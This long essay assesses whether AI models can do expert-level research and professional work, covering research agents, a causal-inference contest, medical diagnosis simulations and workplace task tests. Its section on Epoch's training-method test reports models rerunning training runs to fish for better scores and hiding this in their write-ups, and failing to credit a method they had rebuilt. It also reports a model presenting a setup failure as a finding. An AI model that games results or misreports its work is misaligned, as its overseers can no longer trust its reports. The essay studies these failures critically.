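Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfectly repeatable ratings. If the reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.6 (invented figures), a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as only 0.24, and a study of this size would usually fail to detect it. Ratings of proposals may therefore have some value, but a high rating is not enough to conclude that a particular idea will lead to good research.

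That is also a problem for human proposals and for funders that rely on them. But the experts' average ratings of the human ideas were about right on three of the four scales, while they overrated the model's ideas by one to two points. A model that has learned from thousands of papers may be better at writing proposals that sound promising than at coming up with promising research. Newer models may well have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and results may differ for research on topics other than prompting, but ratings of proposals alone would be poor evidence of either.

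### Agents that do the whole project

In these studies people still did the experiments. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the entire project. They took the main questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data.

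The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional computing for experiments and full web access. For each original paper, one of its authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. These graders had spent months on the same question, and are much harder to impress than someone who reads the paper for an hour.

The persona paper got 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the paper on tables got 1, a "Strong Reject". The agents had done all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors at this stage.

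The agents also began with sensible hypotheses, which resembled the original authors' first approaches. Their problems began when these hypotheses failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways of detecting the change in the data, mostly on artificial examples. When none worked, it argued in its paper that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

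The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own.

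A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in similar ways. The model did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused.

Two questions are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the test's design. These biases might get a borderline paper rejected, but they are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2, especially since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

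### Reinventing a known method

Measured results depend less on a grader's taste. Epoch AI tested whether models could devise a training method as good as one people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to beat a strong existing method. The models had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

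GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when the methods were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous comparison gives 35%, but it doesn't account for how much GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their own records show that they recognised this as misleading. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. The agents in the NeurIPS test, by contrast, dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason for the difference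 is that Epoch's task was to raise a score, whereas a paper can report a negative result.

Newer models did better, but apparently because they knew of SDPO from training, which makes the test less informative. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and didn't credit the method even though it had searched the code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, gave up after some discouraging experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Neither matched the original paper, and nor did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

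Agents do much better when they can improve a score step by step than when they have to match a real invention. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including speeding up the training of a small language model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery. The best methods worked well, including on a test the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is useful research, but the benchmarks had already defined what counted as success.

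Results like these also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving and becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye think that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

### AI-written papers that passed peer review

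The best evidence on the other side is that some AI-written papers have got past peer reviewers. In 2025 the company Sakana AI entered three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system in a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Later that year the company Intology reported that the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

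Doctoral students aim to get papers accepted, so these results deserve some weight. An ACL paper would be a respectable part of a dissertation. But Kirgis and colleagues point out how much luck goes into a conference's decisions. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if judged again.

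Those two figures also imply an acceptance rate. If the committees accept equal numbers of papers and disagree on a share d, each accepts a share d/2 that the other rejects. With an acceptance rate of a, the proportion of accepted papers that the other committee would reject is

(d / 2) / a

For d = 0.25, this proportion is one half when a is 0.25, so about one paper in four got in.

Because acceptance depends so much on chance, the number of papers a developer submits matters. If a weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance (an invented figure), a developer who submitted ten such papers would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one accepted, and could then announce that an AI had passed peer review. Sakana's result is more informative than most because the number of submissions is public. One of its three papers was accepted, at a workshop, where standards are usually lower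 than in the main conference.

Reviewers also have limited time, and NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. A reviewer may therefore accept a paper like GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up, in which the method sounds new but the reruns are missing. Acceptance is better evidence that a paper looks like good research than that its results are true. Human authors benefit from the same weakness in peer review, but they usually know what they left out and have a reputation to lose.

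### How often would people fail?

Most human research projects don't produce a breakthrough either, and many doctoral projects fail. An agent's failure is evidence that it falls short of a doctoral student only if a student with the same time and help would have been more likely to succeed.

If NeurIPS accepts one submission in four, an author of average ability who submits two papers will have both rejected 56% of the time (0.75²). Someone who initially thought "the agent is as good as the average author" and "the agent will always be rejected" were equally likely should be only 64% confident of the second after two rejections. The two rejections alone are therefore weak evidence, and most of the evidence comes from the very low scores and the record of what the agents did.

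The human projects in the Stanford study were not successful on average either. Their overall score of 3.97 is almost exactly the level that the review form describes as "Ok" but a rejection at a major conference. The team published eight randomly chosen projects in full, three from human ideas and five from the model's, and none reached an average of 6, which is just above the acceptance threshold. The researchers who carried out the projects were experienced, with an average of about 15 earlier papers each. However, they were working on someone else's idea and couldn't change the method when it failed, so their own projects would probably go better. Some of them developed the work further, and at least two of the resulting papers appeared at an ICLR workshop.

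Epoch AI's test is even harder to judge without a human comparison. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and researchers try many methods that don't. A good doctoral student trying to invent something comparable, with 3,000 hours of computing and no internet, might also achieve less than 15% of its gain. The test shows that the models could not match a successful human invention, but not that they were worse than a typical researcher under the same conditions.

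A fair trial would give doctoral students and agents the same questions, budgets and tools, and have experts grade the results blind. Chen and colleagues came closer to this by giving 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours on the same benchmarks as the agents. Equal hours are not quite fair to people, though, because an agent can run experiments around the clock and rewrite a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. Six days would also be very little for a student, since the original work for the NeurIPS papers took months.

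More time would probably not have helped the agents. They stopped with money and hours left, after their own reviewer had told them that the paper wasn't good enough. Students in that position might also fail to produce a publishable paper, but most would use the remaining time, ask for advice or try another approach. The original authors had first tried similar approaches and then found better ones.

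Doctoral programmes can tolerate failed projects because students learn from them, and a third project usually goes better than the first. There is less evidence that AI agents improve in this way. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI researchers in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could keep notes on what they had learned. After 30 games, the models played no better. Comparing students and agents on one project each would miss this difference, so a fairer comparison would follow both through several projects in a row.

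## Models and specialists given the same task

The most direct test of a PhD-level claim gives a model and qualified people the same instructions, then scores both against a known answer. The scores depend much less on a grader's taste than they do in OpenAI's GDPval, and the task can be professional work rather than an exam question. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test using a statistics contest, and Microsoft ran one using medical diagnosis. The statisticians beat the model in the contest, but in Microsoft's test the model beat the physicians by a wide margin.

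### A contest with known answers

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that works out what effect something had. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training course raised people's pay, but people chose whether to take it. Those who took it may have been better educated to begin with, so any higher pay could be due to their education rather than the course. Statisticians have many methods of adjusting for such differences, but in real studies they rarely find out whether the adjustment worked.

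The 2016 American Causal Inference Conference held a contest in which the organisers knew the correct answers. They took 58 background variables from a real study and simulated who received a treatment and what happened to them afterwards. This gave them 7,700 datasets, each with a known true effect on the people treated. Contestants never saw the data, only written instructions on the file format and on how the datasets would differ. Each entry was a single script that had to estimate the effect in every dataset, with a 95% interval.

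Teams of PhD statisticians submitted nine entries. The organisers added six old or deliberately simple methods for comparison, and after the contest they built nine more entries from the best features of the originals.

Perrett and colleagues gave the contest's instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model specialised in programming, and had it write 20 scripts independently. In a pilot it had done better than ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The contestants' code was never public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised a winning entry. Its training data could have included a 2019 article about the contest's lessons, co-written by Hill and Scott, two of the four researchers. If so, the article didn't help much, because none of the scripts used Bayesian Additive Regression Trees, a family of methods that has consistently done well on this kind of problem.

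The main score was root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of how far the estimates typically are from the truth:

RMSE = √( (1/7700) Σ ((estimate_i − truth_i) / σ_i)² )

For each dataset i, this takes the error, divides it by the standard deviation of the outcome (σ_i) and squares it. The RMSE is the square root of the average of these squares. Statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large, so a script with an RMSE of 0.8 would be nearly useless. Squaring makes big errors count for much more than small ones. For example, nine errors of 0.1 and one of 10 give an RMSE of 3.2.

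The second score, interval coverage, is the share of the 95% intervals that contain the true effect. It should be 95%, and a lower figure means the script is overconfident. A script could reach 95% by giving very wide intervals, so the researchers also compared the intervals' average length.

### What happened to the 20 scripts

| Result | Scripts | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 | Coding errors |
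| Ran, with extreme errors | 5 | RMSE of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion |
| Ran, but did poorly | 4 | Clearly worse than most of the statisticians' entries |
| Competitive on average error | 8 | Similar RMSE to the contest's middle-ranking entries |

Even the eight competitive scripts estimated uncertainty less well. Their intervals were wider than those of most of the statisticians' entries but contained the true value less often. None of the 20 scripts matched the best entries, although the model could draw on ten more years of published research.

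The choice of method almost completely separates the good scripts from the bad. All eight competitive scripts used causal forests, a machine-learning method, through a free software package that specialists had written. The other nine scripts that ran used weighting methods, which the model programmed from scratch.

Weighting makes the untreated people resemble the treated ones. The script first estimates each person's probability p of receiving the treatment, then gives each untreated person a weight of p / (1 − p). Someone with p = 0.5 has a weight of 1, and someone with p = 0.99 has a weight of 99. But if the script estimates p = 0.9999999999, the weight is about ten billion, and that one person outweighs everyone else combined. Two of the model's scripts capped p at 0.99 to prevent this. The two with the largest errors had no cap, which probably explains the size of those errors.

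Perrett and colleagues also point to conceptual mistakes. The instructions warned that the relationships in the data could be non-linear, but several scripts treated them as linear. The first script also applied its weights to the treated people instead of the untreated. Such mistakes are easy to make, and even the corrected formula that the researchers print beside two of the scripts seems to contain a slip, since it adds a list of numbers for the treated people to a list for everyone.

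### How reliable is 12 out of 20?

Twelve of the 20 scripts ran without extreme errors. Calling all twelve usable is generous, because four of them did poorly. If each new attempt has a 60% chance of being usable, and attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row are usable is

0.6³ = 0.216

or about 22%. A company that had the model write scripts for three separate studies would usually get at least one bad analysis. Twenty scripts are a small sample, so the true share of usable scripts could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would put the chance of three in a row between 6% and 48%.

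The 60% success rate is much more useful to someone who can tell a good script from a bad one, because the chance that at least one of three attempts is usable is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. Many of the failures were easy to spot. Three scripts crashed, and four had an RMSE above 1,000, so running those four on enough test data would have revealed an impossible answer. The fifth extreme script was off by almost three standard deviations on average, which should look suspicious to anyone who knows that 0.8 is a large effect.

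The smaller errors are more worrying in practice, because a user without training in statistics would have no reason to doubt a plausible estimate from one of the four poor scripts, or an interval that was too narrow from one of the eight good ones. A benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong counts a slightly inaccurate estimate and one that is off by billions as the same failure. It also can't show whether a model would succeed at the same task twice unless the testers repeat it. Perrett and colleagues measured both the size of errors and the variation between runs, which few benchmark studies do.

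### Was it a fair contest?

The teams had somewhat more chance to check their work than the model did. Each team chose one method to enter and could test it on invented data beforehand, whereas Perrett and colleagues ran the model's scripts as written. Their results are therefore closer to a comparison of finished work with first drafts, and a statistician's first draft may crash too. It would be fairer to compare a team's entry with a script that the model had tested, repaired and chosen from several attempts.

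This also affects the comparison of consistency. The RMSEs of the statisticians' entries had a standard deviation of 0.029, against 58 billion for the model's scripts, or 709 without the two worst. But the first figure is the variation between experts who each submitted one chosen method, while the second is the variation between one model's attempts. To measure a statistician's own consistency, the same person would have to write 20 scripts, starting afresh each time. The statisticians' entries were also less uniform than the 0.029 suggests, because two of them gave intervals that were on average five to six standard deviations wide, too wide to be useful.

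People's scores can vary widely on the same test as a model. In *AgentClinic*, a benchmark of simulated consultations, three physicians followed the same instructions as the models and scored 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62%, plus or minus 3.3 points. Three people are far too few to measure physicians' ability, and the two margins may not measure the same thing, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts perform consistently.

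The nine original entries are also a small sample. Leaving out the crashes, which a team could have fixed before the deadline, five of the model's 17 scripts had extreme errors and none of the original entries did. If five such failures were distributed at random among the 26 scripts, all five would be the model's about 9% of the time. The contest is therefore decent but far from conclusive evidence that the model fails badly more often than these specialists.

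An RMSE in the billions also doesn't show how many datasets a script got wrong. A single error of 19 trillion standard deviations would be enough to produce the worst script's RMSE, so that script may have given reasonable answers for most of the other datasets. The fifth extreme script, by contrast, must have been wrong by a similar amount on most datasets, because its average error (−2.8) is close in size to its RMSE (3.07). The median error, or the share of datasets with an error above some limit, would have made the scripts easier to compare.

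Perrett and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that a better prompt might have produced better scripts. They answer that writing one would take expertise in statistics and programming, so the results would partly reflect the prompt writer's skill, and that the statisticians needed no such help. This is convincing for a prompt that names the right method, but less so for an instruction such as "test your script on simulated data before you submit it", which requires no knowledge of causal inference. Still, a good statistician would run that test without being told, and the contest should also measure whether a model does.

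The second objection is that the eight competitive scripts prove the model can work at an expert's level. The researchers reply that even these scripts fell short of the best entries, and that expertise requires consistency. They are right about the claim they tested, because someone who produced a badly wrong analysis in one attempt out of four would not pass for "a legitimate PhD-level expert". But the model's ability still matters to users who can check its work, and a simple rule to use a tested package instead of programming the method from scratch would have prevented all five extreme errors.

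OpenAI has since released several newer models, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the 40% failure rate is mostly of historical interest. An agent that could run its own code would probably have caught the three crashes and the most absurd estimates. It is harder to guess whether newer models give better intervals, because a script with overconfident intervals runs without producing any warning.

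### Hard diagnoses in simulated patients

Microsoft researchers wanted their comparison with physicians to be closer to a consultation than to an exam. Most medical AI gets all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 New England Journal of Medicine case reports from 2017 to 2025 into simulated encounters.

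A physician or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case report and reveals a finding only if asked for it. If the physician or model orders a test that the patient's doctors never did, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case. Nori and colleagues did this because, in early trials, the diagnostician could infer from the reply "Not Available" that the line of inquiry was wrong.

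A second model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a scale from 1 to 5, and counts 4 or 5 as correct. A score of 4 means the diagnosis has a minor gap that would leave the treatment largely unchanged. Physicians who checked 112 of the judge's verdicts agreed with all but five, and thought four of those five were too strict. They also reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

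Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best separate them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the others' work. The Chinese news article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026) retells an example from the MAI-DxO paper. A patient had suffered for months from falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

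The first version of the study, from 2025, shows what the five roles contribute. Costs include the tests and $300 for each visit.

| Diagnostician (2025 version) | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3 was nearly as accurate alone as in the cheaper version of MAI-DxO, so the roles in that version mostly saved money. The roles raised accuracy more for some other models, and by 11 points on average. The cheaper version scored 60 points higher than the physicians and spent less, so ordering too few tests does not explain the physicians' low score.

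### What the physicians could use

The physicians in the 2025 study had a median of 12 years' experience, but PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* notes that they could not consult colleagues or reference works. Doctors would normally use both when a patient is difficult to diagnose.

Microsoft relaxed one of these restrictions in the version it published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced as *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). In *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the hard journal cases. Generalist physicians were right in 22% without references and 36% when they could use textbooks and web searches. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

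Access to references raised the physicians' score on the hard cases by 14 points, so the system was 2.3 times as accurate as they were, down from nearly four times. On the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice, it was 1.7 times as accurate. Quoting only the "four times" figure from Microsoft's first announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, therefore overstates the lead. But the system's 47-point lead over doctors with textbooks and the web is still much too large for errors by the judge to explain.

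The choice of physicians also affects the comparison. According to 박, TechCrunch pointed out that the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners, while hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. A kidney specialist might do much better than a generalist on a rare kidney disease, but someone would first have to realise that the kidneys were the problem.

A rough calculation shows how much better the doctors might have done as a team than alone. If five doctors each had an independent 36% chance of finding the diagnosis, at least one would find it 89% of the time (1 − 0.64⁵). A real team would do worse than that, because a case that puzzles one doctor tends to puzzle the others, and the team would also have to recognise the right answer among the five proposed. Its score would probably fall between 36% and 89%. Testing real teams would be expensive, but they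 are the fairest comparison for a system that imitates a team.

The comparison with generalists is still informative, because many patients see only a generalist, at least at first. A system that does better than that doctor on a difficult case could be valuable even if a specialist would also have solved it. But the comparison doesn't support the claim that AI beats the best available medical care, or that it is as expert as each specialist.

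### What simulated cases leave out

In the simulation, the gatekeeper answers in clinical language, so questioning it is rather like searching a medical record. Real patients forget when a pain started, leave out embarrassing facts or describe dizziness as weakness. A doctor also has to notice things that nobody mentions, such as a tremor or a smell of alcohol, and perform the examination properly. The simulated patients also don't get worse while waiting for a result.

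The journal's cases also have a definite diagnosis worth publishing, which many real patients lack. People often see a doctor about symptoms that go away without anyone finding the cause, and a system that is good at thinking of rare diseases might order too many tests for these patients. The journal cases can't show how often this would happen. The emergency cases are better in this respect, but they too come from written hospital records, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on the project's website, *SDBench*.

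The judge scores how serious each error is, but the headline accuracy counts all errors equally. A score of 3 means that the diagnosis is in the right category but has a major error, while a score of 1 means that acting on it would probably lead to harmful care. If most of MAI-DxO's errors scored 3 and most of the physicians' scored 1, the gap in safety could be much larger than the gap in accuracy. If the reverse were true, it could be much smaller. The 83% accuracy also does not show whether the system would give the same patient the same diagnosis twice, because it was measured across different cases.

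EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. A correct diagnosis helps only if it comes in time and changes the treatment. Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### The American Medical Association's objections

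Seven weeks before the *Science* paper came out, doctors were already arguing about whether such studies show that AI outperforms them. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had reviewed hundreds of studies in the Journal of the American Medical Association. *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming* (Landymore, 2026) describes their conclusion that for medicine's cognitive work, care by AI alone is "likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care". They list five basic tasks that they believe AI already does better than doctors, including getting information from patients, diagnosing them and managing chronic disease.

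John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the studies in the review were simulations rather than blinded experiments. He added that others contradict its conclusion, such as one in which most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from chatbots. He sees potential in these tools, but wants doctors to use them within a care plan governed by a physician.

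Whyte's first objection also applies to MAI-DxO, and is strongest against the claim about care by AI alone. To show that AI does better without a doctor than with one, researchers would have to compare AI, doctors, and doctors using AI, preferably on real patients. Microsoft's headline comparison includes only the first two, and trials of people working with models are separate evidence. But simulations are quite good evidence about diagnosis from written information, and Whyte's objection doesn't explain why physicians did so much worse than the system at that.

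His other example concerns a different task. A model that can diagnose a case from a well-organised record may fail when a worried patient types in half the symptoms. This seriously weakens the claim that AI is better than doctors at getting information from patients, but not the claim about diagnosis. Both sides also have a stake in the debate, since Khosla invests in technology companies and the AMA represents the profession that AI would replace.

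Another study in *Science*, published in April 2026, addresses part of Whyte's complaint, because it used real emergency patients' records and its graders did not know who had written each diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 matched and often outperformed the doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus explained a heart inflammation. But in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the press release too optimistic. The release credited the model with better emergency-room decisions, but the model had given second opinions on paper and managed no patients.

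### Why the winner changes

Even within diagnosis, results depend on which step researchers test. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models on 29 standard cases. All the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Yet o1 had done very well at differential diagnosis, so results for the same skill can also depend on the cases and the scoring method.

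The people chosen for comparison can change the result just as much. The model's eight good scripts would have roughly tied with the average entry in the statistics contest and would probably have beaten the simple methods, but they lost to the best entries. MAI-DxO clearly beat generalists working alone, but nobody knows how it would do against a hospital's specialists discussing a case together. Neither result justifies a claim about "experts" in general.

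Rules about checking work also affect the comparison. If the model could test three scripts and reliably pick the best, it would have a competitive one about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), compared with 40% for a single script. It would still fall short of the top statisticians, but it would look far more like a colleague. Microsoft's most accurate version of MAI-DxO combined several answers into one, while each physician had to work alone.

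In a fair comparison, both sides would have the tools, time and opportunities for checking that they would have in practice, and each would repeat some of the tasks. The conditions need not be identical. Barring doctors from searching the web because a model answers from memory makes the conditions more equal but the result less useful, since no hospital would impose such a rule. Researchers who want to know whether a model can replace a specialist should compare it with that specialist's normal work, including consulting colleagues.

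## Real work graded to an employer's or client's standard

Specialists rarely get complete instructions for their normal work. A manager might ask for "the usual chart for Thursday" and leave the employee to find the data, follow the house style and realise that readers won't know the abbreviations. Some of what the employee needs may be in an old email or a colleague's spreadsheet, and some requirements are so obvious to the office that nobody has written them down.

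Several recent tests are designed to recreate parts of real work, and a submission passes if an employer or client would accept it. This standard is stricter than a hard exam's, because a client who finds that a third of a report is wrong will send the whole report back, whereas a student who gets 65% on a hard exam has usually passed.

The tests are realistic in different ways. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares OpenAI's GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects but, like GDPval, gives the model only the information it needs. APEX-Agents uses invented tasks but hides the relevant files among duplicates and half-finished projects. All three give the model one set of instructions and grade one result, without the questions and feedback that are part of most jobs.

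### A researcher tries to hand over his own tasks

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. He judged each result by whether he would use it, and he would not have used any of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

The first task was to rebuild a web page that lets visitors experiment with an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had the academic paper and the original page to work from. It quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the official ones, and some features were missing.

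For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article from survey data that Ho supplied. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions and explained the results with claims the data didn't support. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds, as his colleagues would for him. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided he would rather start again.

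The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. The work is tedious and takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy and paste the whole text, so it read the article one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

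AI did worst on the task that needed the least expertise. Ho also finds writing an article easier than building the web page, but he expected AI to take longer to learn to write one. He gave AI a 50% chance of managing the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028. He gave it at most a 10% chance of managing any one of them by the end of 2026.

Ho chose tasks he thought would be hard for AI, spent little time on instructions and was the only judge. The models are also old now. His trial is most useful as a description of how work can look finished and still be unusable.

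### Eleven tasks and a rubric

Epoch turned the idea into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, and nobody helped.

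*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored AI models on the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For example, when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart no longer made its point.

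As with XpertBench's scores, a model that meets 65% of a rubric hasn't necessarily done two thirds of the work. The items it gets right may be the easy ones, and a single mistake can ruin everything that depends on it. GPT-6 Astra made such a mistake when it ran a pilot experiment to measure the abilities of other models. It set too low a limit on the number of tokens (small pieces of text) the models could use for their reasoning and answers, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

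Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models can each solve 80% of the problems, but one reasons at length and runs out of tokens in 22% of its runs, regardless of the problem. Its measured score would be 0.78 × 80%, or 62%, and the report would wrongly describe it as much the weaker model. The report could still meet most of a rubric, because the code might run, the statistics might be correct and the charts might be clear. A careful researcher who saw so many empty answers would have suspected the setup first.

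The client also can't tell which third of the rubric the model has failed without checking every item. For Ho, that checking made rewriting the article more attractive than repairing it. Models can help only to a limited extent with the checking because they tend to overrate their own work, a problem Owen and Bye had also found when models tried to invent a training method.

Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if a person had written it. This test is harsher than it sounds, because Epoch's staff also revise their own work, and Ho says he usually gets a lot of comments on a draft. A new employee with one attempt and no feedback might also fall short of 100%.

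The average also leaves out some of the models' successes. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks the models master, they will always seem to fail the test, however much of the work they have taken over.

### Two models that tie on benchmarks

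Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. The two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

With so few tasks, some of the gap may be luck. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), the standard error over 11 tasks would be 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be only just statistically significant. Still, such a gap between models with the same benchmark scores suggests that the index doesn't measure something that matters at Epoch. In the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas,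 settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These weaknesses wouldn't lower a model's score much on a test with an answer key.

Epoch's test and GDPx both set out to measure valuable professional work, but they rank Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in opposite orders. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, although they found it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2's higher rank on Epoch's test therefore doesn't make it the better worker in general. An employer would learn more from trying both models on a few of its own tasks than from either ranking.

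Whether a piece of work passes can also depend on whom the employer would otherwise have paid to do it. Two Claude models failed to reach the level of an Epoch employee at analysing a data centre, but did reach that of a contractor.

### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also made Humanity's Last Exam. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Brand and Burnham report that the freelancers spent an average of 29 hours and charged an average of about $600 per project. The projects include product animations, floor plans, musical arrangements and web pages, because the makers wanted work that people could judge by looking or listening.

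The model gets the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work at least as good. The evaluators are told to think like a reasonable client. Brand and Burnham point out that little else is known about how they judge the work, and that some might go mainly by appearances.

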